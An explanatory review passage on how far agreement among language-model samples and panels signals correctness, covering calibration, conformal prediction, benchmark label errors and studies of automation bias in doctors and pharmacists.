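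Knowing which company made a model is a poor guide to which other models will make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, compared 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though that figure is inflated if it includes questions only one model missed.

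### What a panel's agreement is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common choice among 100 people. For k models whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number of votes is

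n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit with a different mathematical model, in which the difficulty that all the models share leaves some uncertainty that adding models cannot remove.

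All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. They were wrong on 37% of the pairs where they disagreed, so the error rate was about a quarter as high when they were unanimous. Many of the pairs are ambiguous, and "wrong" here partly means differing from most people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) also reports models differing from human judgment in similar ways. Three models diagnosed students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions, and they agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human reference labels.

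In Manrique and colleagues' study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best one. They conclude that voting doesn't help because the best model beat the vote. That seems too harsh, since the vote was a clear improvement for anyone who didn't already know which model was best.

Agreement between models can be excellent evidence that an answer is right in mathematics. Liu's panel of four models was unanimous on 85% of the 500 competition problems and right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, the published rates imply that the panel was unanimous on only 26 of 198 questions and that 20 of those 26 answers matched the reference.

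A panel of different models can answer more accurately without giving a better uncertainty score. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, voting across models was 12 to 17 percentage points more accurate than voting over the same number of samples from one model. Yet the AUROC for predicting correctness from agreement was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for the panel, possibly because weaker models also disagree with right answers.

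In radiology, agreement among a larger panel of models was a good indicator that the majority was right. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice questions and measured majority strength, the share of models that chose the most popular option. Median majority strength was 0.88 for the 153 questions where the majority was right and 0.56 for the 16 where it was wrong. The reported effect size corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91, which is high, though 16 wrong majorities are too few for a precise estimate. On one question, at least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer.

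### Learning from a second model

Tan and colleagues use the second model differently. In their cross-model probe, it reads the first model's answer and never writes its own.

1. The first model answers the question. The classifier from the earlier tests, trained on labelled answers, reads that model's internal state and produces an error score.
2. The second model, called the verifier, receives the same question and answer. Another small classifier, trained in the same way, reads the verifier's internal state and produces its own error score.
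3. The program takes a weighted average of the two scores, (1 − λ) × first + λ × second. The researchers choose the weight λ that works best on a separate set of labelled answers.

If the first score is 0.2, the second is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the combined score is 0.5. It is higher than the first score because the verifier's score indicates much more uncertainty than the first model's internal state did.

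Adding a verifier improved detection of consistent errors for all four models on both science and trivia questions. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training examples came from the same question set as the test, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from the other set. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with science training examples and from 0.73 to 0.83 with trivia examples.

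Some of this gain probably comes from the verifier containing more knowledge. When Llama 3.1 70B checked Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight on the verifier was 0.85, and the verifier's score alone did nearly as well as the combination (0.874 against 0.879). But a 3-billion-parameter Llama also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, although its own score was slightly worse than Qwen's. That gain must come from information that Qwen's internal state lacked or that its classifier missed. The probe needs access to the internal states of both models, which rules out most commercial ones.

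Another approach is to learn which patterns of agreement to trust. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to choose among the answers of three small open models, based on how similar the answers are, each model's stated confidence and its past accuracy. After training on questions with known answers, the program got 60.3% of 800 new questions right, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. These figures need confirming, because the study is small and some of its examples seem to involve more than the three models it tested.

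Simpler corrections achieved much less in Kohli's tests. Weighting each vote by the model's past accuracy, or by an estimate of its typical mistakes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved. These methods use only general information about the models. Kallem's program also uses the content of the answers to each question, which may explain why it gained more.

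### The same answer for different reasons

Models that give the same answer may not give the same reasons for it. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but the overlap between their lists was only 0.088. Overlap is the number of concepts on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists of five that share one concept have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.

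Bolla and colleagues warn that models which agree on an answer but give different reasons don't necessarily corroborate each other. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 0.03 to 0.14. The low overlap between models may therefore mostly reflect variation in which concepts a model lists and how it words them. And if two models did reach the same diagnosis through different reasoning, that would normally make their agreement more convincing.

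The study also tests whether the listed concepts affected the answer. The researchers remove one concept at a time from the question, ask the model again and check whether its answer changes. The causal faithfulness score is the share of listed concepts whose removal changes the answer. For a question about a newborn with a heart defect, three of the five removals changed the answer, giving a score of 0.6. The average over all the questions and models was 0.23.

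This score describes how an explanation relates to an answer, and a high value doesn't indicate that the answer is right. Correct answers averaged 0.21 and incorrect ones 0.40. The paper calls this a paradox, but it has a fairly ordinary explanation. If several clues point to the right diagnosis, removing any one of them won't change the answer. An unsure model may switch answers after any small edit, or for no reason.

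### Many readers of one source

Models trained differently can still make the same mistake if they read the same evidence. To test this, Farajiamiri and colleagues also gave all 34 models the same report on each question, compiled from a radiology reference collection. The reports raised average accuracy from 74% to 81%. They also made the models agree more, with median majority strength rising to 0.97 when the majority was right and 0.59 when it was wrong.

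Yet the majority was wrong in 20 cases, up from 16. At least 80% of the models agreed on a wrong answer in three cases, up from one. In the worst cases, about 27 of the 34 models switched from the right answer to a wrong one after reading the report.

Without the reports, the majority answer was right on 153 questions, more than any single model (the best got 148). With the reports, the majority was right on 149 and the best single model on 154. These differences are small enough that they could be chance, but we would expect them if the shared reports made the models' errors less independent. A hospital would probably still want the reports, because they helped most of the models, but it shouldn't treat agreement among models that read the same report as separate confirmation.

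In *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models from three vendors read the same corrupted documents. Their agreement reached 0.96 while about 99% of the answers were wrong. The paper concludes that independence comes from keeping the evidence separate, not from using different vendors. For instance, a system could answer the question from each document separately and compare the answers, so that one bad document would corrupt only one of them.

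## Scores checked against known answers

No amount of sampling shows how often answers with a given score turn out to be right. Questions with known answers do.

### Recalibration

The simplest way to use labelled questions is to group past answers by score, calculate the share of correct answers in each group, and report that share instead of the raw score for new answers. Suppose all ten samples agreed on each of 500 past answers, and a pharmacist found 460 of them correct. The next answer with perfect agreement then gets a confidence of 92% instead of 100%. This figure accounts for the overall rate of consistent errors, but it can't identify them, because a wrong answer repeated in all ten samples gets the same 92% as a correct one.

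Checking a model's probabilities against known answers can show that they need a large correction. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,816 four-option exam questions in English. On 69% of the questions, the model gave its answer a probability above 0.99, but only 66% of those answers were right.

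Mariya corrected the probabilities with temperature scaling, which applies the formula for sampling temperature to the options' probabilities but uses labelled questions to choose T. The best value was about 8.7. With only two options, this would change probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.69 and 0.31. On questions not used to choose T, the expected calibration error fell from 0.39 to 0.07. The table shows one test on 1,408 questions.

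| Average confidence after scaling | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 169 | 92% |
| 75% | 271 | 75% |
| 65% | 248 | 62% |
| 55% | 244 | 47% |
| 45% | 277 | 36% |
| 36% | 180 | 32% |
| 29% | 19 | 37% |

A tally would replace the 83% in the top row with 92%. But tallies are unreliable for bands with few answers. The top row is compatible with a true rate between about 87% and 95%, while the bottom row, with 7 right answers out of 19, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 59%.

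The size of the improvement also depends on the correction method. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples to correct the confidence that DeepSeek-V3.2 stated when rating the emotional arousal in a text. One standard method cut the calibration error from 0.534 to 0.028, but temperature scaling cut it only to 0.313. Temperature scaling probably did worse because it can only pull this kind of confidence toward 50%, and judging from the figures, the model appears to have been right about a fifth of the time.

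Recalibration brings confidence scores closer to actual accuracy but doesn't necessarily make them more useful. Mariya also tested Jais, a small model built for Arabic, which got 31% of the Arabic questions right. After scaling, its calibration error was only 0.04, but 98% of its answers had a confidence near 27% or 33%. The AUROC was 0.58, so the score was little help in deciding which answers to check.

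### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled questions to build a set of answers for each new question. The sets contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses in advance. Suppose we have 99 labelled questions and want the sets to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time.

1. Sample the model ten times on each labelled question. The question's score is 1 minus the share of samples that gave the right answer. It is 0.3 if seven samples were right and 1 if none were.
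2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. The result is 90, so the 90th smallest score is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose own score is at most 0.8, meaning every answer that at least two of the ten samples gave.

If seven samples named G12C as sotorasib's target, two named G12D and one named G12V, the set would contain G12C and G12D.

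If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right answer. Ties can only raise this chance. The proof assumes nothing about the model, which may be badly biased or full of consistent errors, but it does assume that the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from one pool.

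A weak model still meets the target, but with larger sets. In Mariya's tests, the share of sets containing the right answer was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. With a 90% target, Qwen's sets for the English questions contained 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter of the sets contained all four.

The 90% is an average over cases like the calibration cases and over the batches of 99 we might have drawn. For any one batch, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

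The coverage rate is the share of answer sets that contain the right answer, not the probability that a particular answer is true. When Qwen's set contained a single answer, that answer was right 87% of the time. The overall coverage rate was higher, partly because a set of all four options always contains the right answer. Out of 1,000 questions, about 246 got such a set. The other 754 sets contained the right answer about 659 times, which is also 87%.

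The guarantee doesn't apply to each subgroup either. Qwen's rate varied from 81% in microbiology to 96% in its best subject, though some of that spread is chance because there were only 74 microbiology questions. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease made without a language model. The method did better than its target for most patients, who were easy to predict, and worse for high-risk groups. These deviations cancelled out, so the overall rate looked fine.

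One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but every group then needs its own labelled cases. A 90% coverage target requires at least nine per group, because with eight the formula uses the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist. In the Alzheimer's study, separate thresholds corrected coverage for most high-risk groups but not the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also notes that methods that protect subgroups often return much larger sets.

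### Certifying a whole system

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system may prefer a single figure for all its answers. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proposes one that works with any commercial model. The system answers each calibration question ten times, and a person checks whether the most common answer is right. The reliability level is the number of questions where it is right, divided by one more than the total number of questions, so 93 right out of 99 gives 93%. GPT-4.1's level was 94.6% on grade-school mathematics.

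Checking 50 to 100 answers takes little work and is much better than reporting agreement alone. Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right, but this holds only on average over calibration batches, because the level depends on the batch. If the most common answer were right 90% of the time, about a third of batches of 99 would produce a level above 90%.

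Mouzouni also tested conformal sets built from GPT-4.1's sampled answers. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they fell short on three of five tests, with 84% on academic questions, 79% on film recommendations and 71% on programming. The sets could contain only answers that the model had produced, and on many questions it never produced a right one. In theory the set should then include every possible answer, but such a set would be useless.

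Mouzouni attributes these misses to gaps in the model's ability, not to a failure of calibration. On questions where at least one of 20 samples was right, the sets contained a right answer at least 96% of the time. The diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't help a user much, because nobody can identify those questions without already knowing the answers.

The main theorem in Li and Long accounts for the possibility that a system did well on a batch of labelled questions by luck. It also allows for developers trying several prompts, sample sizes and voting rules on the same questions and keeping whichever did best, a common habit that usually makes the chosen setup look better than it is.

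Suppose a developer lists M setups in advance and tests them on n labelled questions drawn independently from one source. Let q be a setup's observed error rate and p its true error rate. In its simplest form, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every setup and every n at once:

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n

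The left side measures the gap between the observed and true error rates. The right side bounds that gap and shrinks as n grows. Because the inequality holds for every n, the developer can look at the results after each question and stop at any point. The full theorem is a PAC-Bayes bound, which also covers random mixtures of setups and lets the developer favor some setups beforehand.

If the chosen setup makes no errors on 256 questions, with three setups and δ at 0.05, its true error rate is at most 7.0%. A developer who had fixed one setup and the number of questions beforehand could claim a limit of about 1.2%. The limit is much higher when the developer can look at results before choosing the setup and the number of questions. In a larger test, GPT-4.1 mini got 3.9% of 659 grade-school problems wrong and the same share of another 660, while the certified limit was 10.9%.

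In 8% to 22.5% of Li and Long's random splits of their data, an ordinary 95% limit for the winning setup was lower than that setup's error rate on the remaining questions. Their PAC-Bayes limit was never too low in 12,000 selections. Mouzouni's level is much closer to the observed accuracy and simpler to compute, but the PAC-Bayes limit is safer for a developer who has compared many setups. Both describe an error rate over many questions, so neither can show whether a particular answer about sotorasib is wrong.

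### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Labelled questions can also train the model itself. In Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, ten small open models learned to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The training and test questions covered different topics.

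The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04 before training, and rose to 0.73 after it. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while a small classifier estimated the trained models' confidence from their internal states. Still, the improvement appeared for every model and every set of questions.

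Yax and colleagues then tested what the models had learned to predict by comparing the trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the model's answer to its maximum possible value. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

| Qwen3.5-9B, trained and tested on | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
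|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic questions | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the learned confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although training had rewarded only accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, even when the model's accuracy was close to zero.

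Arithmetic seems to be different because its test questions closely resembled the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the learned confidence went back to matching consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the learned confidence matched consistency instead of accuracy.

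A plausible reading is that a model can learn which kinds of question it gets wrong, but applies this knowledge poorly to unfamiliar questions, where it relies instead on how settled its answer is. Tan and colleagues' classifier similarly detected consistent errors less well when its labelled examples came from another set of questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's consistent errors may be undetectable from within the model. Their evidence comes from small models recalling facts, so it doesn't settle what a larger model, or one that reasons before answering, could learn.

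### When the cases change

All these methods depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones, and even superficial differences can make them work less well. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) put the same texts into capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. Correcting the scores with a tally from the original texts reduced that error to 0.169, while using a new tally from the capitalised texts reduced it to 0.116.

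A model update has a similar effect, because the new version may give different answers with different scores. Mouzouni recommends repeating the calibration with fresh data after an update. That requires knowing about the update, and a company can change a model without telling everyone who uses it.

When a new law or medical guideline changes the right answer to a question, the model's answer and its score stay the same. For example, Cochrane changed its conclusion about antibiotics for children's urinary infections. A tool validated against the 2011 conclusion would have been marked correct for answering that the evidence was insufficient, but by 2019 the same answer would have been out of date. Neither more samples nor the old labelled questions would reveal the change.

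Which cases reach the tool can matter just as much. Suppose a hospital calibrates the tool on a random sample of its questions, of which 90% are routine and 10% are hard. The conformal sets contain the right answer for 94% of the routine questions and 54% of the hard ones, which averages to 90%. But doctors can answer most routine questions themselves, so half of the questions they bring to the tool are hard. The sets then contain the right answer only 74% of the time, although the model, the hospital's questions and the threshold are unchanged.

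If the hospital knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for this by weighting each calibration case. Each hard case would count five times as much as before, and each routine case 0.56 times as much, which would loosen the threshold and make the sets larger. This correction assumes that the right answers have stayed the same, so it can't account for a new law that changes them.

### Where the known answers come from

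Sometimes the known answer is wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked every answer marked wrong in a test of 100 trivia questions. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, while DeepSeek Flash had correctly answered eight. Fixing such mistakes and dropping one disputed question raised the model's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%.

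They point out that a confident right answer marked wrong because of a bad label can't be told apart from overconfidence. But they didn't check the answers marked right, so their audit could find only labeling mistakes that had counted against the models, and would have missed any false answer that matched a false reference.

Medical test sets have worse problems. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found unanswerable questions, including one that referred to a missing photograph and one whose four options were only the letters A, B, C and D.

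The best-documented case is MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its makers had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts from each note, and a script calculated the reference answer from them. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times without seeing the original, and kept a result if at least four agreed. They conclude that at least 27% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes.

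Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the original references in 10 cases and the recalculated references in 37. These cases were deliberately chosen as the worst, so the original references' 80% mismatch rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset. Gemini's answer differed from the physician's in 13 cases, even though at least four of five runs had agreed. Only one physician reviewed each case, so some of those differences may be the physician's mistake.

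Ye and colleagues estimate that the original references made leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. Those references would also distort a conformal threshold. Out of 99 calibration cases, about 27 would have a wrong reference and 72 a right one, so to cover 90 references, the prediction sets would have to include at least 18 of the wrong ones. The guarantee would still hold, but only for including the reference answer, whether or not that answer is right.

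Using experts removes some of these errors, but experts also miss things and disagree. In Cecil and Freedman (2026), *Beyond Majority Vote*, medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. On average, each caught only about 21% of the errors that medical experts later confirmed. GPT-5 also looked for errors. Judged by the sections on which all the first reviewers agreed, only 2% of its flags were correct. Once the medical experts had ruled on the disputed sections, the figure was 90%. (The experts had read GPT-5's comments, which may have swayed some of them.)

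When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement of about 80%, because they marked nearly 90% of the sections as wrong. They saw mostly disputed sections and would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

For many questions in medicine and law, expert opinion is the best available reference. A court may settle a legal question, but most questions never reach one, so test writers usually have to rely on lawyers' opinions. A score validated against expert opinion estimates the chance that an answer matches the experts'. That may be what a hospital or law firm wants, and expert opinion is normally better evidence than a model's agreement with itself. But if the model has learned a mistake that the experts also make, a recalibrated score, a conformal set and a reliability certificate will all treat that mistake as a correct answer.

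## How doctors respond when a system seems sure

Hospitals that use language models usually leave the final decision to a doctor. In that case, an uncertainty score can make patients safer only by changing what the doctor does.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking and judgment. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. If a program checks whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription, a pharmacist makes the first kind of error by rejecting a correctly filled bottle because the program flagged it, and the second by handing over the wrong pills because the program didn't flag them.

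A low uncertainty score could lead a doctor to trust a wrong answer or to leave it unread. Suppose a model always wrongly answers that sotorasib acts on G12D, and the screen shows a green mark because all ten samples agreed. A doctor who trusts the mark might give the drug to a patient whose tumor it doesn't target. Another doctor, with thirty answers to check in ten minutes, will probably spend the time on the ones marked uncertain and never read this one. The score is meant to draw attention to uncertain answers, but it also takes attention away from consistent errors, which all look safe.

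### When the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors who have been taught to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 of them, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

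Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the planted errors.

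The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the 14 points don't measure how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Some of the loss may come from not getting the correct advice that helped the other group.

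In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 dermatology questions each. After giving an answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

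Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA, and only one of the 46 did worse. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they responded depended heavily on how they judged the citations.

| What happened | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and a physician who had been wrong switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
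| CORA was wrong, and a physician who had been right gave up their answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. Relying on apparent support helped more often than it harmed, producing 93 corrections and 15 harmful reversals. But Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it, so the gap between 65% and 8% probably overstates the effect of the citations themselves.

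Qazi's physicians saw diagnostic recommendations and Chanda's saw answers with citations, but neither study displayed an agreement score. The results show that trained doctors can follow wrong advice that looks sound, but not whether "ten out of ten samples agree" would sway them more or less than a citation does.

A well-written explanation can have a similar effect to a citation. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from OpenAI models. Higher-quality explanations lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that a reader would accept a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model suggested synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive account of the scan. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion, but the patient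 had a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave about 21 clinicians real case records, some with software that highlighted relevant behaviors and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. Each group was about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. Only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so these percentages are very rough.

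Explanations can also help people notice errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study in which heatmaps of the areas the AI had relied on cut the rate of biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even with the heatmaps, about one in six deliberately manipulated cases misled the senior radiologists.

### Showing doctors the confidence

A trial with pharmacists came fairly close to testing an agreement score. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) used an image model that identifies pills in a bottle. The model made 50 predictions for each image, with a different random part of its network switched off each time, and a histogram showed the 50 probabilities. The histogram had a sharp peak when the predictions agreed and a flat spread when they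 didn't (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*).

Thirty pharmacists each checked 100 bottles without help and 100 with the model's advice to accept or reject each one. Half of the pharmacists also saw the histogram. The model normally identifies 98.5% of images correctly, but the researchers picked cases so that its advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

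| The AI's advice | No AI help | Advice only | Advice and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: reject a wrongly filled bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right: accept a correctly filled bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong: accept a wrongly filled bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong: reject a correctly filled bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures for no help repeat because they depend only on how the bottle was filled.)

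When the advice was wrong, pharmacists who saw the histogram did better than those who saw only the advice. But the improvement in errors of omission is very uncertain, because the AI wrongly approved only two bottles and each group therefore made only 30 such decisions. Pharmacists got 25 of them right with the histogram (83.3%) and 23 without it (76.7%). The evidence on errors of commission is stronger, with 207 of 240 decisions correct with the histogram and 195 of 240 without it.

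When the advice was right, the histogram helped pharmacists catch wrongly filled bottles, but they also rejected about 53 of 900 correctly filled bottles that the AI had told them to accept, compared with about seven in the group without the histogram. Over all 100 bottles, they made slightly fewer correct decisions (93.1% against 94.2%). Lester and colleagues still prefer the histogram, because an unnecessary second check does less harm than the wrong drug. That seems reasonable for a pharmacy, provided the extra checks don't overwhelm the staff.

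These results are split by whether the advice was right, but not by how closely the 50 predictions agreed. They therefore don't show how pharmacists responded to wrong advice when all 50 predictions agreed, which would be the closest match to a consistent error.

The program also told the pharmacists after every bottle whether they had been right, an advantage most doctors lack. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, found that those who saw the histogram trusted the AI more by the end of the trial, but lost more trust than the others whenever it approved a wrong drug. A doctor who learns of a mistake weeks later, or never, has less chance to adjust.

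Tsai and colleagues tracked the pharmacists' eyes during the same trial. About 19% to 26% of their fixations went to the AI's panels, yet they looked at the picture of the filled pills as often as they did without AI. This counts against the idea that reassuring advice simply draws attention away from the evidence. However, the pharmacists had to decide on every bottle with its picture in front of them, so the trial doesn't show what people do when they can skip the cases that look safe.

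In breast imaging, an AI's low confidence seems to affect doctors more than its high confidence. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians judge ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the clinicians saw a top probability below 90%, they trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no probability. When it was 90% or more, trust and agreement rose by amounts that could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial rise in trust.

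Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and suggest that the clinicians relied on the AI too much. The evidence for this is weak. The round without probabilities always came before the others, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison, and the results don't separate right advice from wrong. The same table lists a much larger drop of 8.7 points for low confidence as statistically insignificant. Both entries could be correct only if the second estimate's margin of error were about 30 times as wide as the first's, so one of them is probably a mistake.

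A system's displayed confidence may also affect how sure doctors are of themselves, but the only available measurement shows a small difference. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their own confidence at 7.82 on average when the classifier was confident and 7.69 when it was uncertain. When they couldn't see the classifier's certainty, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47.

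The wider literature is similarly mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which covered explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits such as better diagnostic accuracy, and 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led people to infer more certainty than the AI's output justified. At least seven studies must therefore have found both.

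### A falling override rate

Hospitals often track how frequently doctors override an AI's advice, and a high rate can mean that the tool is wasting their time. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, by Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), reports override rates of 99.3% for diagnoses with a confidence of 70% to 79%, 48.1% for those between 80% and 89%, and 1.7% for those between 90% and 99%. No doctor accepted or overrode anything in the study, so these rates don't show that doctors accept confident advice.

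The researchers had Qwen 2.5 diagnose 6,689 past cardiovascular cases and rate both its own confidence and the clarity of its explanation. A formula then decided whether to accept each diagnosis. For the explanations that the model rated clearest, the formula was

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

Similarity measures how closely the model's diagnosis matches the one in the patient's record. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. The program counted a diagnosis as overridden if its score was below 0.55.

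Suppose a diagnosis has the highest possible confidence, 1, but the wrong length and a similarity to the recorded diagnosis of only 0.1, the lowest value the formula allows. Its score is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.14, or 0.67, so the program accepts it. Because high confidence alone is enough to get a diagnosis accepted, even if it barely resembles the recorded one, the low override rate for confident diagnoses is largely a product of the formula. The overall override rate fell from 87.6% to 33.3% as the researchers adjusted their method, but that drop doesn't show that any doctor's trust increased.

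A hospital couldn't use this formula on a new patient either, because measuring similarity requires a diagnosis a doctor has already made. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's decisions with doctors' decisions, which would be a much better test.

Even if real doctors had made the decisions, overriding only 1.7% of the confident diagnoses would be reassuring only if nearly all of those diagnoses were right. The formula accepted about 2,258 of the 2,298 diagnoses in the top confidence range. (The paper's text gives 390 overrides there, but its totals imply 40.) About 45 patients would have a wrong diagnosis if 98% of the accepted diagnoses were right, and about 565 would if 75% were right. The override rate would be 1.7% in both cases, and the study doesn't report how many accepted diagnoses were right.

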